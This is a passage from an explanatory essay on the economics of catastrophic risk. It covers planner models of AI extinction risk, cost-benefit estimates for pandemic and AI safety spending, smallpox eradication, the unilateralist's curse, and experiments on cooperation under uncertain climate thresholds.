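The planner in Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is far more cautious. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year and that people discount the future at 3 per cent. If utility has a curvature of 2, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of only about 1 in 100,000. If utility is logarithmic, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45 per cent.

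The tiny acceptable risk depends heavily on the model's starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the level at which life is just worth living, and working backwards from their results gives a starting level of about 47,000. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model, and further growth adds almost nothing to utility. Putting Jones's ratio into their formula raises the acceptable risk to about 8 per cent.

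Growiec and Prettner also estimate that a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Consumption in their model grows so fast that this sacrifice would only delay reaching each level of wealth by about seven years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They may be right, but Parson's objection to Posner's asteroid figures applies here too, because they do not estimate how much risk the money would remove, whereas Jones at least makes an assumption about it.

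### Why faster growth could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that in the long run there is usually no trade-off between growth and survival. Their argument concerns the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose, as an invented example, that a certain level of technology carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. A world that takes a century to get past that level runs a risk of about 10 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if it takes fifty years. If it never gets past that level, it will eventually suffer the catastrophe.

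Moving faster helps only if something safer lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect this, even when each new technology is more dangerous than the last. Their planner chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. If A is the level of technology, the hazard rate is:

Hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

Both exponents are positive, so the hazard rises with technology and falls as people sacrifice more. The model also assumes β is larger than α, which means a society can become safer by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. While people are poor, they value an extra dollar of consumption highly and have less to lose, so the planner sacrifices nothing and the hazard rises. Once they are richer, they value an extra dollar less and have more to lose, so the planner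 spends enough to bring the hazard down. Faster growth makes that safer period come sooner. Expecting a richer future also makes it worth spending more on safety now.

In their illustrative simulation, which starts in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and begins to fall around the middle of this century. Humanity's chance of never destroying itself, counted from today, is about 65 per cent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. Even an ideal decision-maker would accept the remaining 35 per cent chance of ruin, because reducing it further would mean giving up too much consumption.

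The result holds only if the curvature of utility is above 1. With logarithmic utility, the planner never cuts the hazard fast enough, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. The high curvature that makes Jones's planner reluctant to gamble makes a rich society in this model willing to pay for safety.

The argument depends on two further conditions that matter more in practice. The first is that all technologies speed up together and safety policy keeps pace. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, as international rules might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster technology can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. The second is that the danger comes from living with a technology. If it comes from developing the technology, as in Jones's model of AI, going faster may only bring the same risk forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed has an ambiguous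 effect on this kind of risk, although good policy widens the range of cases in which speed helps.

### What one government would pay

A national government can do a similar calculation for its own citizens. Shulman and Thornley do so for the United States, starting from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 17 per cent over the century, or 1.85 per cent a decade at a constant rate. Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. An American therefore has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one over the next decade, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

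Shulman and Thornley project that a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, better virus detection, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than 400 billion dollars over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At 7 million dollars each, the low end of the range used by the US Department of Transportation, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars. Even if the government paid everything at the start and got the benefit only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year would leave a benefit of 646 billion dollars, still well above the cost.

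About 517 billion dollars of that would go to Americans who are already alive. The case therefore doesn't depend on benefits to future generations or foreigners, so free-riding alone cannot explain a government's failure to buy the package. With a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of 11.8 million dollars per life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, which Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

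The package breaks even if it lowers the risk by a little over 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure of 0.1 leaves only a modest margin, and it is based on judgement rather than measurement. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer, because the world has experience of pandemics. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. Lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect those measures to cost.

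They also describe a hypothetical project that would cost 1 trillion dollars and lower the risk by the same 0.1 points. By their cautious calculation, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. The economists Timothy Besley and Avinash Dixit included this difference in a 2019 model of climate catastrophe with several regions. In their model, every region adds to the stock of greenhouse gases, and the chance of disaster rises with that stock. A region that counts only its own losses will therefore pay less for a given cut in emissions than the whole world would.

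### Losses without a limit, and several catastrophes at once

All these calculations treat extinction as a finite loss. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that expected losses from climate change could be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. The result depends on how quickly the probability of terrible outcomes falls as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that consumption will fall below a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will fall below a hundredth, and so on, with each further tenfold drop a hundred times less likely. With a curvature of 2, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times more to people who are ten times poorer. Each further tenfold drop therefore adds the same amount to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, and the total has no limit. A planner who took this literally would give up almost everything today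 to save a little more for the future.

Weitzman thought such slowly thinning probabilities, known as fat tails, naturally result from having too little evidence about extreme warming. He didn't recommend unlimited spending. Setting a floor under consumption makes the value of a future dollar finite, but that value then depends on the floor. In the example above, if consumption cannot fall below a hundredth of today's level, a dollar in that future is worth about 10 times a dollar now. If the floor is a ten-thousandth, it is worth about 19 times a dollar now.

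William Nordhaus, who built some of the first economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if that value were unlimited, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains. Societies can also learn that warming is worse than expected and change course. Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity, but the worst cases still matter, and Weitzman was still right that a cost–benefit estimate can depend mainly on outcomes for which there is almost no evidence.

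Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that when a planner faces several catastrophes, it can be a mistake to prevent every one that passes a cost–benefit test on its own. In a hypothetical case with seven independent threats and a curvature of 2, society would give up 20 per cent of its consumption to remove any one threat, and removing one costs 12 per cent. All seven pass the test, but under Martin and Pindyck's formula the planner should remove only four.

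The reason is that the benefits add up while the costs multiply. Removing the first threat improves the planner's position by 25 per cent. Each later removal adds the same amount to a larger total, so the fourth brings an improvement of 14.3 per cent and the fifth 12.5 per cent. Each removal also takes 12 per cent of remaining consumption, which is worthwhile only for an improvement of at least 13.6 per cent, so the planner stops after the fourth. This matters little for cheap projects such as an asteroid survey, but a planner cannot simply add together the recommendations of separate studies of AI, pandemics and climate change when each calls for spending a large share of GDP.

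### The objection that a planner has no rivals

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that an early version of Aschenbrenner's growth model assumes away most of the problem by using a single planner. A planner for the whole world would have no use for nuclear weapons, for example, since countries keep them because they fear one another, and growing richer would not remove that fear. One reply was that the neglect of future people matters more than rivalry between countries.

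Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model allows a rough comparison, because both kinds of neglect lower the value a planner places on the future, and spending on safety depends on that value. Ten identical countries that each count only their own citizens behave like one planner who values the future at a tenth of its worth. With the parameters of the paper's simulation, and the value of the future otherwise unchanged, this planner would start making sacrifices for safety more than 70 years later than one who valued the future fully. At any level of technology where both planners were making sacrifices, the hazard rate would be about six times as high under the planner who valued the future less.

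In Jones's model, counting one future generation triples the value at stake. For the United States, counting foreigners multiplies the lives at stake by about 25, or the economic value by about four if countries are weighted by their share of world output. On these figures, ignoring foreigners does at least as much harm as ignoring the next generation. Ignoring future generations is worse only for someone who gives substantial weight to many of them, as longtermists do.

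Besides undervaluing one another's safety, rivals may each take extra risks for fear of falling behind. The comparison leaves out this second effect, which the commenter's objection emphasises. Growiec and Prettner recognise that competition could force the leaders of AI companies to gamble, and they suggest that logarithmic utility captures part of this pressure by making the planner more willing to take risks. This is a poor substitute for modelling the pressure itself, because a company that gambles only because its rivals do would welcome an agreement to slow down, while a planner who likes the gamble has no reason to stop.

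## How separate efforts add up to one level of risk

The ten-country example assumed that a unit of safety effort lowers the chance of catastrophe by the same amount whichever country supplies it. But one country where a disease still circulates can undo the work of all the others, and a single spacecraft might deflect an asteroid for everyone. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three rules for combining separate efforts into one level of protection and showed that the rule affects how far people fall short. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, calls such a rule a social composition function.

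The economist Scott Barrett later sorted global problems in much the same way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). The table applies each rule to the ten countries and pairs it with one global problem. Each country's effort is x, and the costs are the same as before. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest effort is multiplied by ten, so that ten equal efforts achieve as much as under the sum rule.

| | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
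|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ | 10 × min(x₁, …, x₁₀) | max(x₁, …, x₁₀) |
| Example | Cutting emissions | Eradicating a disease | Deflecting an asteroid |
| Nash equilibrium | 1 unit each | Any equal effort from 0 to 10 units | 1 unit from one country |
| Planner's choice | 10 units each | 10 units each | 10 units from one country |
| Share of surplus lost | 81% | Between 0 and 100% | 81% |

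A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, so countries' emissions cuts add up. The earlier ten-country example used this rule, which gives each country a strong incentive to free-ride.

Under the weakest-link rule, a country gains nothing by doing more than the least active of the others. Until it catches up with them, each unit it adds raises the minimum and is worth 10 billion dollars to it. The next unit costs less than that until the tenth, so the country will match the others at any level up to ten units. Every common level in that range is therefore an equilibrium, and the highest is the planner's choice. Nobody can free-ride, because a country that holds back lowers its own protection too. But if all ten are stuck at one unit, they waste the same 405 billion dollars as before, this time because they lack assurance that the others would do more, which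 is a coordination failure in the strict sense. Hirshleifer thought this rule might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their duty.

Under the best-shot rule, one country supplies one unit and the other nine supply nothing. The planner would have that country supply ten units, at a cost of 50 billion dollars, to spare the ten countries a total of 100 billion in expected damage. The loss of 81 per cent assumes that some country acts. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid costs 5 billion dollars and that each country would lose 10 billion if it struck. This is a game of chicken with ten players. If the countries cannot agree who goes first, there is an equilibrium in which each holds back with a probability of 93 per cent, and nobody acts 46 per cent of the time. If only two countries were able to act, the chance that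 neither did would be 25 per cent. A country with a space programme and much more to lose would probably pay for the deflection itself, and the others' free-riding would then do no harm.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules. The results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. However, participants moved in turn, so those who moved later could see what others had contributed and needed less assurance than a government that has to guess what others will contribute.

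### Smallpox and its last countries

Smallpox is the only human disease the world has eradicated. A disease dies out in a country once the immune share of the population reaches a critical level. In *Global Disease Eradication*, Barrett gives this level as 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one patient would infect if nobody were immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the critical level is about 83 per cent. Eradication requires every country to reach the critical level, so success "hinges on the country that does the least", as Todd Sandler and Daniel Arce wrote in a passage Barrett quotes.

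The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Soviet proposal to eradicate smallpox in 1959 but left the work to national campaigns. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, WHO spent about half a million dollars a year on the programme in the early 1960s, 0.2 per cent of its regular budget. In 1966 smallpox still infected 10 to 15 million people and killed 1.5 to 2 million. That year WHO's member states voted by a margin of two for an intensified campaign with a budget of 2.4 million dollars, or about 50,000 dollars for each country that needed a programme.

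The smallpox campaign introduced a forked needle that let each vial of vaccine protect four times as many people. Its teams increasingly searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone nearby. Within two years, 17 of the 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox. But the disease kept crossing borders. It returned to Botswana from South Africa, and refugees brought it back to Bangladesh during its war of independence. By September 1973 it was still endemic in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Health workers stopped transmission in Ethiopia in 1976, during a civil war, but refugees had taken the virus into Somalia, where the last endemic case occurred in October 1977.

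International donors paid 98 million dollars to eradicate smallpox, and the countries that still had the disease paid 200 million. In the late 1960s smallpox had been costing the world about 1.35 billion dollars a year. Poor countries bore roughly 1 billion of this, mainly through the lost work of people who died. Rich countries spent the other 350 million to keep out a disease they no longer had. The United States gave about 14 million vaccinations in 1968 alone, and nine people died of complications from the vaccine.

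In *Eradication versus control*, Barrett estimates that the benefits of eradicating smallpox were about 450 times the cost. He discounts an annual saving of 1.35 billion dollars at 3 per cent, which gives 45 billion, and divides this by the roughly 100 million that donors paid. Including the other 200 million, which the affected countries spent, would lower the ratio to about 150. Arguably it should be left out, because most of these countries spent little more on eradication than they had already been spending on control, according to Donald Henderson, who led the campaign and is quoted in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*.

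The last countries needed help for different reasons. India had a strong incentive to eliminate smallpox, since it stood to gain about $150 million a year for a total extra cost of about $17 million. Barrett explains that India had tried but failed because it lacked the technical and managerial skills. Ethiopia had a weaker incentive. *Towards the endgame and beyond* notes that the country had a mild form of smallpox and that famine was a much bigger problem.

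Eradication can become a prisoner's dilemma when the last country with the disease has too little incentive to eliminate it. That country counts only its own benefit, and immunity abroad has already reduced its risk of importing the disease. Suppose eliminating the disease would cost it $5 million, save it $3 million and save the rest of the world $100 million. The country won't act even if it is sure that every other country has eliminated the disease, but it will if they pay it slightly more than $2 million.

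Someone still has to pay. Smallpox eradication saved the United States about 150 million dollars a year, worth about 5 billion in total, or 50 times the international cost. In theory, free-riding should not have threatened the campaign, because the United States would have come out far ahead even if it had paid for everything itself. But Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, concludes that the campaign "very nearly failed". In its first seven years, all donors together gave less than 200,000 dollars a year in cash. The United States contributed more than any other country, but the campaign met its needs only after others, especially Sweden, gave more.

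Barrett offers two explanations. The American government may have hoped that other countries would pay, or thought it fair that they should, since they would benefit too. The gains within each country were also spread so thinly that no group had much reason to lobby for them. He expected polio eradication to be in governments' interests as well, if they could stop vaccinating afterwards, but the campaign missed its 2005 target. Evidently, good incentives don't guarantee that governments will provide the necessary money or organisation.

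### Risks that any one actor can trigger

Accidents follow yet another rule. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance a year of releasing a dangerous virus, and that these risks are independent. A release is avoided only if all ten laboratories avoid an accident, so the chance of at least one release in a given year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If one laboratory halves its own risk, the total falls only to 9.1 per cent. If all ten do so, it falls to 4.9 per cent. Doubling the number of laboratories, each with a 1 per cent risk, raises the total from 9.6 to 18.2 per cent.

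When the risks are this small and equal, the total is close to their sum, and free-riding is about as tempting as it is with emissions. One very careless laboratory makes the situation more like a weakest-link problem. If its risk is 20 per cent and the other nine stay at 1 per cent, the total is 27 per cent, and even perfect safety at the other nine would only reduce the total to 20 per cent.

A laboratory's precautions are also less useful when other laboratories are careless. If the other nine are perfectly safe, cutting one laboratory's risk from 1 to 0.5 per cent lowers the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If each of the nine has a 20 per cent risk, the same improvement lowers the total by only 0.07 points, because an accident elsewhere is likely anyway.

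*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this effect. Its main example is an airline deciding whether to screen the bags it checks in. Screening them does not protect the airline from bags transferred from other airlines, which it has no time to inspect. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and reached the plane by way of Frankfurt.

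In their numerical example, an airline without screening has a 20 per cent chance of losing a plane to a bag it checked in itself, and a 10 per cent chance of passing a bomb to the only other airline. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, an airline pays 185 to screen or expects to lose 200 if it doesn't, so it screens. If the other airline doesn't screen, the expected cost is 285 with screening, because transferred bags remain a danger, and 280 without, so it doesn't screen. Screening is worth 180 rather than 200 in this case because, one time in ten, a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. It is therefore an equilibrium for both airlines to screen, at a cost of 185 each, and also for neither to screen, at an expected cost of 280 each.

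The price of screening determines which game the airlines play. Below 180, each airline screens whatever the other does. Between 180 and 200, they face the coordination game just described, and this is the only range in which assurance helps. Between 200 and 280, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither screens although both would be better off if they both did.

With more actors, a few can tip the rest into taking care. In a constructed example, five firms share a computer network. Protection would save a firm 200 if the other four were secure, and each unprotected neighbour reduces the remaining saving by a tenth. Protection costs the firms 140, 155, 175, 190 and 195 respectively. When nobody invests, protection would save a firm only 131, which is less than even the first firm's cost. If the fifth firm is required to invest, the saving rises to 146 for the others and the first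 firm joins. The saving for the remaining firms then rises to 162, so the second joins, followed by the third and fourth. The fifth firm now has reason to keep investing even without the requirement, because its protection costs 195 and saves it 200.

*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) works out when such cascades occur among actors who differ. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest group able to tip the others is also the cheapest to persuade. An authority would have to know everyone's costs fairly well to find that group. If the fourth firm's protection cost 210, the cascade would stop before reaching it, and the fifth firm would stop investing once nobody was forcing it to.

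Tipping also depends on precautions becoming more valuable as more people take them. Kunreuther and Heal point out that vaccination can work the other way, because a person surrounded by vaccinated people has nobody to catch the disease from and so has less reason to get vaccinated.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even actors who care only about the common good can create too much risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen judge that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and sprays, so the country with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for everyone. In a real case from 1859, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. The grazier Thomas Austin released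 some because he thought that a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

In the model, each of N actors estimates the value of a project and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates are right on average but contain random errors. If p is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is:

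P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The formula is the same as for the laboratories, with errors of judgement in place of accidents. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor goes ahead by mistake 16 per cent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is about 50 per cent, and with ten it is 82 per cent.

Unlike free-riders, these actors already count the costs and benefits to everyone else, so a tax or subsidy would have nothing to correct. They have to change how they treat their own judgement, or change who decides. They can pool what they know, and an actor who cannot consult the others can ask how good the project is likely to be if everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, an actor in a group of two should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's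 value is above 0.54, and an actor in a group of four only if its estimate is above 1.

Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that the actors take a majority vote and all obey the result, even if they disagree. With five actors and the harmful project above, a vote cuts the chance of a mistake from 58 to 3 per cent. The gain depends on the actors' errors being independent. If all five rely on the same faulty study, they will probably make the same mistake.

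Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic of the five would then decide. If the project's true value were +1, at least one of them would block it 58 per cent of the time, whereas a majority would approve it 97 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be examples.

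They also acknowledge that much progress came from people whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, arguing that loyalty, lack of funding and fear of punishment already hold lone actors back, so a general rule of deferring to others would mostly obstruct good ideas. It also argues that people understand the harm from dangerous technologies such as weapons well enough that well-meaning individuals are a minor part of the problem.

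The history is hard to interpret. People may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, and Ellsberg's colleagues may not have shared his goals, in which case the model doesn't apply. The record also contains only mistakes that humanity survived. It provides a good reason to let people act alone when others can undo the damage, but little evidence about a project that could cause a global catastrophe on the first attempt.

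## Known and uncertain thresholds for catastrophe

Some dangers have a threshold, unlike the one in the ten-country example. An ice sheet may start to collapse irreversibly at a certain temperature, and a fish species may die out once its numbers fall below some minimum. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) showed that a threshold can remove the temptation to free-ride, but usually only if countries know fairly precisely where it lies.

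### Why the location matters more than the damage

In a hypothetical example, ten countries can buy protection at 1 billion dollars a unit, and each would lose 15 billion in a catastrophe. Preventing it takes 100 units, and fewer have no effect. If each country supplies 10 units, each pays 10 billion and the catastrophe doesn't happen. A country that supplied less would save at most 10 billion and lose 15 billion, so no country gains by giving less. But if nobody else supplies anything, a country would have to spend 100 billion to avoid a loss of 15 billion, so it is also stable for every country to give nothing. This is a coordination game, and the ten countries are 50 billion dollars better off in total if they prevent the catastrophe than if they all give nothing.

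In such cases, Barrett writes, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". He also shows why a treaty would hold. If one country pulls out and the other nine commit themselves to slightly more than 85 units, the country that left has to supply almost 15 units or suffer the catastrophe, so leaving costs it nearly 5 billion dollars. In the earlier example, by contrast, the country that stayed out did better than the members.

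However, the threshold does not determine who pays. Any division of the 100 units is stable as long as no country pays more than 15 billion. For example, six countries could supply 15 units each, a seventh could supply 10, and the other three could supply nothing.

If the requirement is instead equally likely to lie anywhere from 60 to 140 units, the average is still 100, but each further unit within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one eightieth. This is worth 15/80 = 0.19 billion dollars to the country that provides the unit and 1.9 billion to all ten together. The unit costs 1 billion, so a country loses about 0.81 billion on each one it supplies, whatever the others do. The coordination game therefore becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gives nothing and loses 15 billion. A planner would have them buy all 140 units, at a cost of 14 billion per country.

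Half-measures don't help here either. The first 60 units have no effect, and the countries have to supply about 129 before they are better off than if they had supplied none.

For a country to keep paying its share, the last unit it supplies must be worth at least what it costs. The range of possible thresholds can therefore be no wider than:

Widest range = loss to each country / cost of a unit

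In the example this is 15 units. The countries could coordinate if they knew that the threshold lay between 93 and 107, but not if they knew only that it lay between 90 and 110. Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect on governments that care only about the average loss. If a catastrophe is equally likely to cost each country 10 or 20 billion, the expected loss is still 15 billion.

The formula also implies that countries can tolerate more uncertainty about the threshold when the disaster would be worse. If each stood to lose more than 80 billion dollars, even the range from 60 to 140 would leave them in a coordination game. Countries might therefore find it easier to coordinate against a danger that threatens everyone's survival than against one that is only expensive, provided that governments count the whole loss. Dividing the world into smaller countries reduces the uncertainty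 they can tolerate, because each has less to lose while a unit of protection costs the same.

Barrett's own model adds that cutting emissions also slows gradual warming and that each further cut costs more than the last. With these additions, a known threshold is not always enough to make countries avoid catastrophe. In his example, 20 countries face a threshold of 600 units, or 30 each. Avoiding the catastrophe is worthwhile for the group if each country would otherwise lose at least 50 (on the model's scale), but a single country will keep to its share only if it would lose at least 421. The two figures differ because cooperating countries would cut 20 units each anyway to slow gradual warming, so going up to 30 costs them little more, while a country acting for itself would cut just one unit.

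Barrett reports that if the countries knew only that the threshold lay between 590 and 610, the figure of 421 would rise to 8,703. This seems to be a mistake, because his formula for one country's best choice gives 590. His broader conclusion still holds after the correction. For a threshold between 500 and 700, the same formula gives 6,800.

### Games with a shared target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put groups of six students in a similar position. Each student received 40 euros and, in each of ten rounds, put 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common fund. If the fund reached 120 euros, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version. The fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate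 change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which reran the game.

With a 90 per cent risk, five of the ten groups reached the target. A student who gave 2 euros a round in a successful group kept 20 euros, while a student in a group that gave nothing could expect to keep 4. Groups did worse at the lower risks, where the target was hardly worth reaching. At 10 per cent, each member of a group that gave nothing could expect to keep 36 euros, so missing the 120-euro target was not a coordination failure.

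Half the groups failed at 90 per cent, which seems to count against Barrett's theory. He attributes this to the rules, which did not let the students communicate, whereas governments negotiate all the time. Later experiments support his explanation. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe one in which three players in each group began poorer than the other three. Groups reached the target much more often if the players could announce non-binding pledges, because the richer players could signal that they would make up the difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* likewise found that communication improved results, even in culturally mixed groups. It kept cooperative players contributing when the group fell behind, but had no effect on committed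 free-riders.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) then tested the theory with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten at 1 euro each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, which represented the benefit of slowing gradual warming. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about 15 euros. Each student first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding. The students then made their contributions once, without knowing what the others were giving.

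When the group needed exactly 150 chips, full cooperation left each student with 32.50 euros, compared with 16 euros if nobody gave anything. When the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each expensive chip bought within that range returned about 20 cents to its buyer and 2 euros to the group. These incentives are nearly the same as in the example with 60 to 140 units.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used the same game to find out how narrow the range has to be for cooperation to succeed. They divided the 15 euro loss by the 95 cents that an expensive chip costs its buyer after the 5 cent return, and predicted that cooperation would fail once the range was wider than 15.8 chips. The table combines the two studies, with ten groups in each row.

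| Chips needed | Loss per player (euros) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15 | 8 | 98% |
| 150 | 10 to 20 | 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 15 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 15 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 15 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| 100 to 200 | 10 to 20 | 0 | 25% |

As predicted, results worsened sharply when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, the six groups that did not make themselves completely safe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it lay between 140 and 160, every group suffered the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the damage did not worsen results.

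Two groups with a known threshold of 150 chips failed, each because one student gave far less than pledged. A sharp threshold deters cheating, but it also lets one cheat make the whole group fail if the group has no margin. The groups that faced uncertain damage happened to buy 152 to 161 chips, and all succeeded.

Students facing the widest range of possible thresholds proposed a group target of 166 chips on average, pledged 158 between them and bought 77. Purely self-interested students would have bought none, and the total was higher partly because many students bought all ten of their cheap chips. But the threshold was at least 100, so these purchases achieved nothing. Students said afterwards that they had used their proposals to encourage others to give.

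The table's 2014 results for 150 chips and for 100 to 200 chips match those from 2012 exactly, so they probably come from the same groups. Each row also covers only ten groups, so eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. But the overall contrast is much too large to be chance, since 18 of 20 groups succeeded when they knew the threshold and none of the 20 facing a range of 100 to 200 chips did.

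### Repeated play weakens the effect

Hurlstone and colleagues ran the ten-round game with 240 people at the University of Western Australia, in groups of six with 40 dollars each. A group that missed the threshold lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. When players knew that the threshold was 120 dollars, nine of ten groups reached it. When it could be anywhere from 0 to 240 dollars, groups gave 101 dollars on average, which gave them a 42 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In an earlier experiment with the same two conditions, the rates of avoiding catastrophe were 100 per cent with the known threshold and about 42 per cent with the uncertain one.

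Uncertainty therefore still did a lot of damage, but cooperation didn't collapse as it had in Magdeburg. Self-interested players would have given about 11 dollars per group, roughly a ninth of what these groups gave. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that repetition helps because players can see whether others are keeping their word.

Another, simpler reason for some of the difference is that the two ranges start at different points. When the range starts at zero, the first dollar reduces the risk, whereas the Magdeburg groups had to buy 100 chips before they reduced it at all. A group that contributed two fifths of the range's maximum had a 42 per cent chance of success in the game that started at zero and no chance in the Magdeburg game. Comparing the two sets of success rates therefore does not isolate the effect of repetition.

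Hurlstone and colleagues report that in an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg (2013), players cooperated more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual damage. Fear of an unknown tipping point therefore seems to make people contribute more, though often too little to keep them safe.

### From students to governments

Students in these games stand to lose very little money. If players care only about average gains and losses, this doesn't matter in theory, because multiplying every cost and loss by the same factor leaves the equilibria unchanged. But governments facing ruin may be much more cautious. Barrett points out that under the assumptions of Weitzman's dismal theorem, each country would want to do everything it could regardless of what the others did, so there would be no need to coordinate. Most of the Magdeburg students described themselves as risk-averse,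 and this made no detectable difference to how they played, but playing for 15 euros is a poor test of how people behave when their survival is at stake.

The games simplify in other ways that probably matter more. Barrett and Dannenberg's students were all equally rich and equally exposed, and they knew the exact range from which a computerised spinning wheel would pick the threshold as they watched, whereas governments argue about whether there is a threshold at all. Each student also bore the full cost of their own choice, while a government may answer to voters or industries who expect others to bear the damage. But governments can also do things that the rules forbade, such as punishing a country that breaks its word.

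The experiments are good evidence that people respond to this change in incentives, since the students faced the same choices and only the range varied. But they cannot show which game governments are playing. Barrett and Dannenberg see a parallel in the climate talks, where countries agreed in 2009 to keep warming below two degrees and then pledged cuts too small to achieve it. The parallel is fair, but countries might have done the same without a tipping point, if they were free-riding on one another's efforts to slow gradual warming.

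### Whether a warning would come in time

Better science might help countries cooperate by reducing uncertainty about the threshold. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and researchers hope to use this "critical slowing down" as an early warning. In theory, though, such warnings would have to be very precise to change what countries do. In the example with 60 to 140 units, self-interested countries would still give nothing if research narrowed the range to 90 to 110, which would eliminate three quarters of the uncertainty. Barrett told Climate Central that the uncertainty would have to fall to near zero, and that it never could.

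Hurlstone and colleagues also ran two versions of their game in which players began with a threshold range of 0 to 240 dollars and learned halfway through, in the sixth round, that it had narrowed. A warning that the threshold lay between 84 and 156 dollars had no clear effect, and groups had a 38 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. A warning that it lay between 108 and 132 dollars raised contributions at once, and groups had a 61 per cent chance. Compared with groups that got no warning, the narrower range produced a statistically significant increase in second-half contributions, but the improvement in the chance of success was not significant.

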